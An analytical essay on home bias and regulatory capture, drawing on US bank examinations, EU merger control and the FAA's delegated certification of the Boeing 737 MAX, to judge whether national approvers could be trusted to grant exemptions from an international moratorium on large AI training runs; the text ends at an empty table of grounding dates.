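# Do national regulators favor domestic firms? Evidence from aircraft, banks and medicines, and what it predicts for AI training exemptions

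## What favoritism toward domestic firms means and how it can be detected

National regulators often judge firms from their own country. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies Boeing's aircraft, and until November 2014 national agencies in the euro area supervised their own countries' large banks. These agencies exist to protect passengers and depositors, but they belong to governments that also want the aircraft to sell and the banks to lend. Many economists, legal scholars and political scientists have studied when industry interests interfere with protecting the public.

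AI may soon pose the same problem. An international moratorium on large AI training runs (the long computations that produce AI models) would probably allow exemptions. One option for granting them is a national approver in each country, a domestic authority that decides which of that country's developers may go ahead. Nobody has run such a scheme, so evidence on whether other countries could trust a government to judge its own developers has to come from older industries. The incentives, at least, look similar to those in older industries. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, describes governments that use AI rules to promote their national interests against other governments, and companies that sometimes try to capture those rules.

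### Bias, capture, forbearance and plain failure

A regulator shows home bias when it treats a domestic firm more leniently than it would treat a foreign firm on the same facts, or than an outside regulator would treat the domestic firm. The definition applies whatever the motive, whether an official is lenient out of patriotism or in return for a bribe.

The term "regulatory capture" does specify a cause. It means that an industry has, through its own efforts, steered its regulator away from the public interest and toward the industry's interests. Capture and home bias can each occur without the other. An agency might favor a whole industry, including foreign firms, or protect a local employer that never asked for help.

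Forbearance is a supervisor's choice not to act on a problem that its rules allow or require it to act on. The term comes mostly from banking and isn't always a criticism. *Should Bank Supervisors in Developing Countries Exercise More or Less Forbearance?* links forbearance to costlier financial crises, but also warns that a supervisor too quick to close weak banks could set off a collapse that waiting would have avoided. A supervisor can also forbear without favoring the bank. In *Bank capital forbearance*, Martynova, Perotti and Suarez model forbearance as the result of a commitment problem. The supervisor wants banks to believe it will intervene, but intervening is expensive, and banks that doubt the threat have less reason to comply.

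A regulator can also approve something dangerous without favoring anyone, so a bad outcome doesn't prove capture. Its engineers may misjudge good evidence, or it may have too few engineers to examine the evidence properly. If the firm lies, the regulator may reason correctly from false facts. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, warns in The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* that laziness, shortsightedness and incompetence can produce policies that happen to favor some interests over others.

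The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Moving a decision to an international body might correct home bias, but it would do little about a firm that falsifies its test results, since the firm can send the new body the same results. In practice the categories overlap, because a government that favors its leading manufacturer can keep the inspectorate small, and an inspector who wants to believe a firm is easier to fool.

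### Why a regulator might go easy

Jobs are the most obvious reason to favor domestic firms, and national prestige often goes with them. Refusing approval can close a factory in a minister's constituency, while nobody sees the accident it prevents. American banking, where state and federal examiners inspect the same banks, provides decent evidence that jobs influence regulators. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) found in *Inconsistent Regulators* that state examiners were more lenient and that, of the explanations they tested, local unemployment had the largest effect.

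Some agencies are legally required to promote the industry they regulate, so leniency can count as part of their job. The Convention on Nuclear Safety forbids this dual role in nuclear power by requiring each member state to keep its regulator effectively separate from any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy (Article 8, reprinted in IFRC 2020). However, the regulator and the promoting body may still answer to the same cabinet.

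Regulators also depend on firms for expertise. The firm usually knows its product better than the regulator does, so the regulator asks it for data, then for help in reading the data. The regulator may eventually delegate its own checking work to the firm's employees, as the FAA did with the Boeing 737 MAX. Long contact can also change how officials think, perhaps without their noticing. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) uses the legal scholar James Kwak's term "cultural capture" for the case in which a regulator absorbs the industry's assumptions and can no longer easily imagine another approach.

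Agarwal and colleagues tested the "revolving door" explanation of favoritism on bank examiners and found no support for it. The press often blames staff who move between agency and firm, because an official who hopes for a job at a company has a reason to be agreeable to it.

A regulator can be lenient toward a firm it has no contact with if the harm falls abroad. Suppose a product's profits and wages stay at home while many of the people it might hurt live elsewhere. A regulator that answers only to domestic voters will then accept more risk than the world as a whole would. Even a diligent, well-staffed regulator may therefore be far too lenient from a foreigner's point of view.

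### Stigler's theory and a stricter standard of proof

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Many economists had assumed that it existed to serve the public. Firms want to use the state's power to coerce to get subsidies, barriers against new competitors, control over rival or complementary products, and fixed prices. A barrier often serves them better than a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it. Firms tend to get their way because each of them has a lot at stake, while an ordinary voter loses only a little and has little reason to study the matter.

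Part of Stigler's evidence came from state limits on the size and weight of trucks. Every American state had such limits by the early 1930s, and the railroads, which were losing short-haul freight to trucks, wanted them low. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on a truck that served one railroad station, but only 7,000 on a truck that served two or more and so competed with the railroad. Stigler compared the weight limits in 48 states with the number of trucks on farms, the average length of a rail haul and the quality of the roads. Limits were higher where farmers had more trucks and where rail hauls were long enough that trucks posed little threat to the railroads. The three variables explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

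These limits may reflect capture, but a legislature that cared only about safety could have written the same ones. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that sparsely populated states would have longer rail hauls anyway, and that heavy trucks endanger fewer people there.

Stigler's captured regulator is too strict, at least toward newcomers. The main worry about AI exemptions is that a regulator will be too weak. Carpenter and Moss call this "corrosive capture", where firms get rules or enforcement weakened below what the law intended or the public interest requires. A national regulator could be both too weak and too strict if it approved the leading domestic laboratory and kept its smaller rivals out.

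Carpenter and Moss think that observers diagnose capture far too readily. Under their standard, anyone who alleges it has to do three things:

- give an account of the public interest that is specific enough for others to show it wrong;
- show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- show that the industry intended the shift and acted to bring it about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

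Under Carpenter and Moss's definition of regulatory capture, neither a motive nor a firm's gain is enough on its own. They concede that this standard may miss some real cases. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the definition exceptionally demanding, with some justification. Carpenter and Moss consider the Civil Aeronautics Board, the defunct agency that controlled entry to the airline business, the American case closest to full proof, but even there they find the evidence of industry intent and action elusive.

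A drug regulator may approve some firms' products sooner than others' even when no firm has political influence. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) shows this with a model in which the regulator watches trial results and decides when to approve. The harm observed in trials is a noisy measure of a drug's true danger, and approval is hard to reverse, so waiting for more data has value. The regulator approves only once the payoff outweighs both the expected damage to its reputation and the value of waiting. It already knows a firm that has submitted many drugs, so it learns less by waiting and approves that firm's drugs sooner. This can hold even if the firm's safety reputation is below the industry average.

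Regulators will often know domestic firms better than foreign ones. A regulator with no preference for domestic firms could therefore approve them faster, and its approval times would make it look biased.

### Three comparisons

Home bias is easier to establish than regulatory capture because nobody has to prove what the industry intended. Establishing it requires a comparison, and there are three main ways to make one.

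One way to detect favoritism is to compare how different regulators treat the same product. A study of American banks is a strong example. Under rules that followed the Riegle Act of 1994, state and federal examiners take turns inspecting the same state-chartered banks, at fixed intervals of 12 or 18 months. Each examination ends in a CAMELS rating, a score for the bank's overall condition. Because the examiners alternate on a fixed schedule, federal examiners should not systematically see banks in worse condition. Agarwal and colleagues found that they nevertheless lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. The gap was widest in the management score, where examiners probably have the most discretion.

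CSBS (2012), the state officials' professional association, objected to an earlier draft. It rejected the premise that the harsher rating must be correct, and added that state and federal examiners' ratings are not independent because they share information and often sit in the same meetings. But such coordination should narrow the gap between their ratings, and the gap was large. Agarwal and colleagues partly answer the question of which ratings were right. They found that states with more lenient examiners had higher bank-failure rates, and that a wider gap between the two regulators' ratings of a bank predicted severe distress later. Both sets of examiners were American, so the study measures the effect of closeness to the local economy, not the effect of nationality.

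Comparing regulators across countries raises further problems. The foreign regulator may favor a manufacturer of its own, so a difference between the two regulators' decisions could come from its hostility as much as from leniency in the home regulator, the authority of the country where the firm is based. The regulator that decides second may also know more, especially after an accident. And some countries accept another country's approval with few or no checks of their own, a practice known as validation. In those cases, agreement between the two regulators is very weak evidence that the home regulator was impartial.

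One way to detect favoritism is to compare how the same regulator treats domestic and foreign firms. The European Commission, the EU's executive, reviews large mergers that affect Europe even when both companies are American. In 2001 it blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, which the US Department of Justice had approved, and American politicians accused it of protecting European industry. *Is EU Merger Control Used for Protectionism?* (Bradford, Jackson and Zytnick, 2018) tests this accusation on more than 5,000 cases, while earlier studies used between 96 and 245. The cases run from 1990 to 2014 (Bradford, 2023, *Can EU merger control resist the turn towards protectionism?*).

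The three researchers tested whether the Commission was more likely to challenge a deal when a non-EU company was buying an EU one, controlling for deal size and other features. They ran dozens of regressions with different definitions and controls, and none showed the Commission intervening more often or more extensively against foreign buyers of European firms. If anything, it challenged them slightly less. Writing for the competition-policy blog ProMarket, the researchers do not claim to have proved that protectionism is absent, but they argue that the burden of proof now lies with those who allege it.

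That seems about right for the average case, but bias in a handful of famous cases would barely change the result of a regression on thousands of routine ones. The Commission clears around 90% of mergers without conditions, and *Market reactions to European merger regulation* (Aktas, de Bodt and colleagues, 2011) counts only 21 prohibitions in its first two decades of merger control. Foreign buyers who expect hostility may also abandon their riskier deals before filing. The foreign deals the regulator does review would then be less contentious, which would make it look fair even if it were biased.

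Aktas and colleagues used a sharper test on a smaller sample, 474 proposed mergers between 1990 and 2007. When a merger announcement drives down the share prices of European rivals, investors presumably expect tougher competition, which is good for customers. A protectionist regulator would object to such a deal, but one that cares about customers would have no reason to. In the 1990s, the Commission was more likely to intervene against foreign buyers when European rivals stood to lose. *European M&A Regulation is Protectionist*, an earlier paper that tested the same idea, called its findings "unambiguous". But Aktas and colleagues found no such pattern between 2001 and 2007. They date the change to around 2002, when an EU court overturned three of the Commission's prohibitions and criticized its economic analysis.

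Both results can be true, because the Commission may have treated foreign buyers no worse on average but been harder on them in the 1990s when a European competitor was in danger. However, the share-price test covers only listed companies and depends on investors judging each deal correctly. Neither study is about a national agency. The Commission answers to no single member state, so its good record may not carry over to a ministry that regulates its country's largest employer.

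Comparing domestic and foreign cases cannot detect leniency that a regulator shows to every applicant. A regulator that ignores harm abroad, for example, may do so for domestic and foreign firms alike, and the two sets of cases will then look the same.

One way to detect favoritism is to compare the same firms before and after a change of regulator. If a bank's rating drops when a new supervisor arrives and the bank has not changed, the old supervisor was probably more lenient. A small example is the Riegle Act, after which state and federal examiners alternated inspections instead of both inspecting a bank in every period. Agarwal and colleagues found that supervision became significantly more lenient once the tougher examiner came only every other time. The largest test of this kind came in 2014, when the European Central Bank took over supervision of the biggest euro-area banks from national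 authorities.

Other things change along with the regulator. Governments tend to replace a regulator after a crisis, so the new one may have a bigger budget and stricter rules, and the economy may be different too. Firms also prepare for the new regulator. The American banks began tidying their books as a federal examination approached, which would make the federal examiner look less strict than it was. A researcher can account for some of this by comparing these firms with similar ones that kept their old supervisor through the same years, since a recession or a new accounting rule should affect both groups.

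## How the FAA delegated the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is one of the best-documented cases of a national regulator approving a dangerous product from a domestic firm. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. A Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a faulty sensor reading triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down as the pilots tried to raise it.

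Most of the evidence on how the FAA came to approve MCAS comes from two investigations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) spent 18 months on *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* and collected about 600,000 pages of records. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report alone, and parts of it read like a prosecutor's case. The second investigation was by the internal watchdog of the Department of Transportation (DOT), which includes the FAA. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2020) published a timeline of the certification, without recommendations, in June 2020 and a critical audit in February 2021.

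### From application to certificate

A company that wants to sell a new airliner in the United States needs a type certificate, the FAA's approval of the design. The company applies to the FAA, and the two agree on a "certification basis", the list of safety rules the design has to meet. The company then writes certification plans, each covering part of the aircraft and setting out the tests and analyses that will show compliance. Someone has to check the results for every plan and formally find that the design complies. The FAA issues the certificate once these findings are complete.

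A company that alters an approved design can apply for an amended type certificate instead. Boeing took this route for the MAX, its twelfth derivative of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, anything the company changes, and anything those changes affect, must meet current safety rules, but the rest of the aircraft can stay under older ones. The company can also ask for an exception if meeting a current rule would be impractical or would add little to safety. In June 2012 Boeing gave the FAA a paper that listed 201 significant differences between the MAX and the previous model, the 737 NG. The paper mentioned MCAS briefly, among the software changes.

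A separate FAA group decides how much training pilots need to move from the old model to the new one. It uses a scale from A to E, where Level A can be as little as printed reading material. Boeing wanted the MAX to get no more than Level B, which meant computer lessons and no simulator time.

### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

Federal law has allowed the FAA to delegate its checking work since the agency's creation in 1958. For a long time the FAA relied on individual engineers, many of them employed by the manufacturers. It approved these engineers itself, and they reported directly to the agency, according to the reference entry *Organization Designation Authorization*. In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) program, under which it authorizes a unit inside a company and the company chooses the unit's members. It required all organizations with delegated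 powers to move to the new system by November 2009.

Boeing appointed, paid and supervised the people who acted for the FAA, and a Boeing vice president led their unit. The FAA approved the unit's procedures and audited its work but did not manage its members. Boeing called them authorized representatives, and their duty was to represent the FAA's interests. However, a representative who held up an approval also delayed their own employer's program.

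In 2016, at the busiest point of the MAX certification, Boeing surveyed its representatives. A whistleblower gave the results to the House committee. Of those who replied, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. These figures could be too high or too low, because unhappy employees may have been more likely to answer and frightened ones may have been less likely. In 2015, the Inspector General had reported similar complaints from his own survey. The FAA opened a formal compliance action against Boeing over the pressure in November 2018, according to the timeline quoted in FlyerTalk's *DOT Inspector General Report Highlights 737 MAX Problems* (2020). It had certified the aircraft 20 months earlier.

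The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 47 employees, of whom 25 were engineers or technical project managers, while Boeing's unit had about 1,500. These figures come from the Inspector General's audit, as reported by Gates (2021) in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*. Both groups also worked on Boeing's other airliners, so these are not headcounts for the MAX, but the ratio of roughly 30 to one suggests that Boeing's employees did most of the work. The FAA also planned to cut the share of its certification resources spent on direct involvement from about 40% to 15%. Three unions that represent FAA certification staff, PASS, NATCA and AFSCME, object to this plan in *Aircraft Certification "Transformation"* (2019).

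Congress encouraged delegation. A 2012 law required the FAA to work with industry on ways to make certification faster and cheaper. A 2018 law, which President Trump signed about three weeks before the Lion Air crash, required progress toward full use of delegation. The FAA had certified the MAX 19 months before the 2018 law, so that law can't explain how the plane was certified. But it suggests that legislators thought the FAA delegated too little, and an FAA manager who kept work in-house would have had little support in Washington.

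A reasonable argument for delegation is that Boeing's engineers know the aircraft better than anyone, so the FAA can leave routine findings to them while its own engineers concentrate on whatever is new or risky. This only works if the FAA can tell what is new or risky. According to the Inspector General's audit, as Gates reports it, the FAA relied on the manufacturer to identify which changes from earlier models mattered. Boeing did not flag MCAS as one of them.

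### Why Boeing added MCAS and how it described it

Boeing developed the MAX under pressure from Airbus, its European competitor. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, whose engines were expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft. Then, in the spring of 2011, American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus planes. Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737 instead. An industry analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with about $10 billion for a new design.

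The new engines were larger, and the 737 sits close to the ground, so Boeing had to mount them higher and further forward. This made the nose more likely to pitch up in certain conditions, which can lead to a stall, where the wings no longer produce enough lift. Boeing added the MCAS software to counter this. MCAS used the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. When the angle got too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to force the nose down. The MAX has two sensors that measure the angle, one on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS used only one. If that sensor broke, MCAS could push the nose down in normal flight.

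Boeing had a large financial reason to keep pilot training short. Under a December 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, it had to cut the price of each MAX by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

Boeing wanted to avoid new pilot training, which MCAS might require because it was a new flight-control function. At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe it as an addition to Speed Trim, a system that 737s already had, because, according to the minutes, emphasizing a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". One of Boeing's authorized representatives, whose duty was to the FAA, agreed to the plan. The House committee found no evidence that this person told the FAA about it.

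Boeing told the FAA that MCAS would seldom activate, so the FAA did not review it in detail, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) adds that the agency's engineers focused on the engines, the spoilers and the landing gear. Those were reasonable priorities for an aircraft with new engines.

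### The hazard rating and the ten-second test

Certification engineers grade each possible failure by its worst likely effect. The main grades are minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic, and the worse the grade, the rarer the failure has to be. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major. The rating depended on the assumption that pilots would recognize the problem and respond within four seconds, a figure Boeing took from federal guidance.

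One of Boeing's own simulator tests cast doubt on the assumption. In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and called the outcome "catastrophic". A single trial couldn't establish how long airline crews would usually take, but a test pilot would presumably respond faster than most pilots. Boeing's engineers thought the result important enough to include in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four authorized representatives knew about it, but none told the FAA, and the rules didn't require them or Boeing to do so.

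According to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*, another Boeing analysis identified the failure of an angle-of-attack sensor as potentially catastrophic but judged it unlikely enough to be acceptable. Boeing treated the analysis as an internal document, so the FAA neither received nor reviewed it.

In December 2015 an authorized representative asked by email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. MCAS was vulnerable, and Boeing delivered the aircraft without correcting this.

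### A stronger MCAS and a shorter manual

Boeing originally designed MCAS for unusual maneuvers at high speed. Flight tests showed that the MAX also needed help to meet the FAA's stall requirements at low speed. On March 30, 2016, two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that let MCAS work at low speeds too and greatly increased how far it could move the stabilizer. Low-speed flight includes the minutes after takeoff, when an aircraft has little altitude to recover.

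After the redesign, Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if one or more components failed. A revised hazard assessment stated that the event would be catastrophic if a pilot took longer than ten seconds to react, but Boeing kept its assumption that pilots would react within four seconds and did not submit the assessment to the FAA.

Within hours of the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let Boeing remove mention of MCAS from the flight crew manual. An FAA official agreed, believing that MCAS still worked as Boeing had first designed it. The House committee says it can't tell whether Boeing coordinated the redesign and the request.

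The FAA's test pilots, who flew the MAX in the final months of certification, knew that Boeing had extended MCAS to low speeds. The engineers who certified the system did not know, nor did the staff who approved the training, as Courthouse News also reported. According to Gates, Boeing mentioned the change in briefings to various FAA staff but played it down. The FAA was partly at fault because one of its offices did not tell another what it had learned.

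In June 2016, after MCAS worked against the pilot's inputs on a test flight, an authorized representative raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, the two problems that later brought the aircraft down. Colleagues at Boeing dismissed the concerns, and the representative did not take them to the FAA. In August the FAA provisionally approved Level B training, which it expected to take about two hours. Pilots moved to the MAX without learning that MCAS existed.

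The FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing by late 2013, 79 of 91 three years later, and all of them by March 2017, according to the Inspector General's timeline as reported in The Columbian. By 2016, Boeing's plans included those for flight controls and the stabilizer, which covered MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The FAA engineer who had reviewed the MCAS safety assessment later told the Inspector General that he was unaware of the stronger version of the system when he recommended delegating oversight of MCAS to Boeing.

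The 87% that the FAA had delegated by late 2016 was not unusual. By 2011, company designees at one aircraft manufacturer had made about 90% of the compliance findings for a new design. The FAA's mistake was delegating MCAS in particular, which it did based on an outdated description of the system.

### FAA managers who overruled their specialists

Several career FAA officials gave the House committee documented cases in which their managers had overruled the agency's own technical experts at Boeing's request. In these cases, the experts had decided that a design was potentially unsafe and broke FAA rules. One example was lightning protection on the 787 Dreamliner, another Boeing airliner. This is some of the most direct evidence of favoritism in the affair, because the FAA's experts had understood the problem and objected. Still, a manager can overrule an expert for good reasons, and the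 committee heard mainly from the people who had been overruled.

The FAA's engineers didn't understand MCAS well enough to object to it. As far as the committee's findings show, nobody overruled a specialist on it.

The committee also drew on a survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff by the research organization MITRE, delivered in draft in February 2020. Of those who replied, 49% believed that the agency would not address safety concerns, 43% thought that it delegated too much to industry, and 34% gave "fear of retribution" as one reason why colleagues don't report problems. Many thought that senior leaders were "overly concerned with achieving the business-oriented outcomes of industry stakeholders". The survey followed two crashes and a year of bad publicity, which probably made the answers more negative. Its questions were also about industry in general, so it is better evidence of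 bias toward manufacturers than of bias toward American ones.

I think the FAA's decision on cockpit alerts is more revealing than its decision on MCAS, because the agency knew what it was giving up.

Most airliners certified since 1982 have a central system that displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. The 737 did not, and current rules would have required something like it on the MAX. Some experts believe such a system could have reduced the confusion in the cockpits of the two aircraft that crashed. In a June 2012 presentation, Boeing staff planned to request an exception, arguing that compliance was impractical. They wanted the finance department's help on "how to structure our cost story", and support from the authorized representatives. The FAA granted the exception, but the Changed Product Rule allows exceptions for impracticality, and a European manufacturer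 with an equally old design might have received one too.

The FAA did sometimes act against Boeing. By 2015 it had 13 open enforcement investigations into problems such as misshapen fasteners, tools left inside aircraft and records falsified by subcontractors. It settled all of them in one agreement, under which Boeing paid $12 million and risked having to pay up to $24 million more over five years. Boeing made more than $80 billion in gross profits between 2010 and 2015, so the settlement can have had little effect on its finances.

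### Concealment, weak rules, thin staffing or favoritism

The House committee blamed regulatory capture for the FAA's failure. In AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement*, the committee's senior Republicans instead argue from the DOT Inspector General's timeline that the FAA had followed its process and had relied on assumptions that it now needed to reexamine. The Inspector General's 2021 audit supports part of each view. It found that the FAA and Boeing "followed the established certification process", but that weaknesses in this process led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. It also found that Boeing's ODA unit was not independent enough.

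Boeing's concealment explains much of what went wrong in the certification. The 2013 minutes record a plan to play down MCAS and the reason for it. In a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training evaluators about the system, but a jury acquitted one of them, the former chief technical pilot, of fraud in 2022. Boeing also learned in August 2017 that a cockpit alert, meant to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagree, did not work on more than 80% of the MAX fleet. It told neither the FAA nor the airlines until after the Lion Air crash.

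Some of what looks like concealment may have been confusion inside Boeing. The MAX's chief project engineer, who approved the 2016 redesign, told House investigators that he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. He couldn't have told the FAA about either. Delegation also makes "concealment from the FAA" a rather odd description, because the representatives who knew about the ten-second test were supposed to monitor Boeing on the FAA's behalf.

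The rules were so weak that Boeing could legally withhold much of this. In early 2019 the FAA's Boeing office reviewed the certification of MCAS and drafted a report that found no breach of the regulations. The House committee took this as proof that the regulations were broken, since two compliant aircraft had crashed. FAA (2022), the agency's summary of its review of the redesigned MAX, lists MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and the amount it moved the stabilizer among the safety issues that Boeing had to fix.

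People disagree about how much the amended certificate mattered. A committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation asked a range of experts whether a new type certificate would have brought closer scrutiny or a safer aircraft, and they consistently answered no. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX told the Senate that this answer was "utterly incorrect", because the amended certificate had let Boeing leave out modern safety features. The engineer has a good point about cockpit alerts, but the argument is weaker for MCAS, which was a change to the aircraft and so had to meet current rules anyway. A new certificate might have helped with MCAS only by making someone study how all the systems worked together.

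Staffing mattered, but probably less than it appears from the numbers. The Inspector General described engineers in the FAA's Boeing office as struggling to balance certification with oversight in a culture driven by schedules, and whistleblowers told the Senate Commerce Committee that FAA certification offices were understaffed. Yet the Boeing office began its first detailed examination of MCAS on January 9, 2019, and had a draft report by February 8. By then it knew where to look because of the Lion Air crash, and Boeing was answering its questions. A month's work by the existing staff could have been enough in 2016 as well if anyone had known that MCAS needed close examination, and more engineers would have made it more likely that someone asked whether it did.

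Favoritism is harder to establish. It could explain why managers overruled specialists, why the FAA accepted Boeing's cost argument, and perhaps why Congress and the agency let 25 engineers and project managers oversee a unit of 1,500. The House report is harder to dismiss as partisan because a Republican-led inquiry by the Senate Commerce Committee found some similar problems. It concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests during the MAX's recertification. But favoritism isn't needed to explain the approval of MCAS, since an impartial regulator with the same rules and the same incomplete documents could easily have made the same mistake. By the standard of Carpenter and Moss, the House committee showed that Boeing wanted lighter regulation and worked to get it, but not that this caused the FAA to miss the danger of MCAS.

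### No foreign manufacturer to compare

Even if the FAA favored Boeing, the MAX case doesn't show that it would have been stricter with a foreign firm. The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, certifies Airbus designs first, and the FAA then validates that approval. So no foreign manufacturer's employees made most of the findings for a large new airliner on the FAA's behalf, which leaves no comparable case to set against the FAA's treatment of Boeing.

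Boeing is also the only American maker of large airliners, which makes leniency toward it hard to interpret. An official might be protecting an American company, but might equally be deferring to a huge manufacturer with a long safety record, or to one the agency has known for decades. In Carpenter's model of drug approval, familiarity alone can produce faster decisions. The problem may also be common across American aviation. The Senate Commerce Committee found undue pressure on engineers "across different manufacturers and products", which points to the system of delegation more than to favoritism toward Boeing.

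The FAA exposed the American public to the same danger as foreigners. Southwest and American Airlines had 58 of the aircraft between them when the agency grounded the MAX in March 2019. Both crashes happened abroad, and only eight of the people on the Ethiopian Airlines flight were American, but the evidence does not suggest that the FAA tolerated the risk because it would fall on foreigners.

Boeing's concealment would have affected a foreign regulator too. DeFazio and Larsen, who chaired the House committee and its aviation subcommittee, quote a 2013 Boeing document instructing staff to present MCAS as an addition to Speed Trim to Europe's regulator, EASA, as well. Investigators went through 600,000 pages of records on the MAX because it crashed. Nobody has done the same for an Airbus that flew safely, to see whether FAA managers also overruled their specialists or granted a costly exception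 for a foreign manufacturer.

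## How other countries' regulators judged the 737 MAX, and what the FAA did next

Many foreign regulators approved the MAX after the FAA did, grounded it in March 2019 and later let it back into service. Comparing their decisions with the FAA's is the closest we can get to testing whether the FAA was more lenient toward Boeing than an outsider would have been.

### Validation before 2019

An airline can't register a foreign-built aircraft until its own country's regulator accepts the design. Repeating the whole certification would take years, so the airline's regulator normally validates the approval given by the manufacturer's regulator instead. It accepts most of the findings and examines a selection itself. An agreement between the United States and the European Union, in force since 2011, sets out how the FAA and EASA do this for each other. The validating agency concentrates on new or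 unusual features and on points where the two sets of rules differ.

This gave EASA little chance of noticing MCAS, which Boeing planned to play down in Europe as well. EASA validated the MAX within weeks of the FAA's certificate. Regulators with fewer engineers had even less chance of finding the problem. All these approvals relied on roughly the same findings, so they are very weak evidence of whether the FAA had been fair.

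Brazil's regulator was a partial exception. It did its own evaluation of pilot training and listed MCAS among the differences that pilots had to learn about, while the FAA had let Boeing leave the system out of the manual. Brazil did not discover that MCAS relied on one sensor, but it showed that a foreign agency could reach a different answer on a specific question by doing its own evaluation.

### The FAA's estimate after the first crash

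On November 7, 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA told pilots in an emergency directive to respond to a faulty sensor with an existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer. FAA engineers had mentioned MCAS in a draft, but the agency removed the reference. It later told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that pilots might have been confused in an emergency by a name that wasn't in their manuals. Boeing described MCAS to airlines three days after the directive, under pressure from customers who wanted to know more about the crash.

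On December 3 the FAA completed an estimate of how many more MAX aircraft would crash if Boeing left MCAS as it was. The agency predicted more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths over the life of the fleet, even with the emergency directive in force. Both published accounts assume a fleet of 4,800 aircraft but give different lifetimes for it. The House committee gives 30 years, or one crash every two years. Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives about 45 years, or one every three.

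The FAA let the aircraft keep flying because it expected Boeing to have new software ready by July 2019. This was less reckless than the estimate of 15.4 crashes suggests, because that estimate covered the full service lives of 4,800 aircraft. If each flew for 30 years, that would be about one crash per 9,400 aircraft-years. The fleet had 387 aircraft by March 2019, so the whole fleet would fly about 225 aircraft-years from December to July. On the FAA's assumptions, the chance of another crash before the fix was therefore only about 2%.

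The weak point was the FAA's assumption, reported by the House committee, that only one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly when MCAS activated by mistake. If the true figure was one in ten, the chance of a crash before July rises to about one in five. There was already some reason to doubt the FAA's assumption. Two crews had flown the Lion Air aircraft with the faulty sensor on consecutive flights. The first landed safely with the help of an off-duty pilot who was in the cockpit, and the second crashed. The FAA apparently did not know about Boeing's ten-second simulator test.

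It isn't clear how far up the agency the estimate went. A review board in the FAA's Seattle office saw it on December 11. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's top safety official, told House investigators that he wasn't familiar with its details, and the agency declined to tell the committee who else had known. Bahrami had returned to the FAA in July 2017 after four years as a vice president of the Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group that represents Boeing and other companies. In February 2019 he described the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off". Careers like his make people suspect a revolving door, but his reasoning was also standard in the industry. He told investigators that pilots are "part of the system", and engineers at every manufacturer rely on crews to handle some failures.

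After the second crash, Congress ordered an outside review of how the FAA estimates such risks. A National Academies of Sciences panel made 13 recommendations for improving the method, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The FAA declined to discuss the December 2018 estimate with the panel.

Foreign regulators also let the MAX fly between the two crashes. They had seen the FAA's directive but not its estimate, which only became public in December 2019, so their decision is weak evidence that they agreed with the FAA. An outside regulator can hardly check the home regulator's decisions if it doesn't see that regulator's own warnings.

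### Who grounded the aircraft first

The Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed on Sunday, March 10, 2019. China's regulator grounded the MAX the next morning, pointing out that two new aircraft of the same type had crashed soon after takeoff. Singapore, Australia, Britain and EASA followed on Tuesday. That evening the FAA's acting administrator said that the agency's review had found no basis for a grounding, and that no other authority had given it data that would justify one.

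Canada acted on Wednesday morning, after its experts found from satellite tracking data that the Ethiopian flight had climbed and dived much as the Lion Air flight had. President Trump announced the American grounding a few hours later. The FAA cited refined satellite data and physical evidence from the crash site.

| Regulator | Grounded the MAX | Allowed it to return |
|---|---|---|
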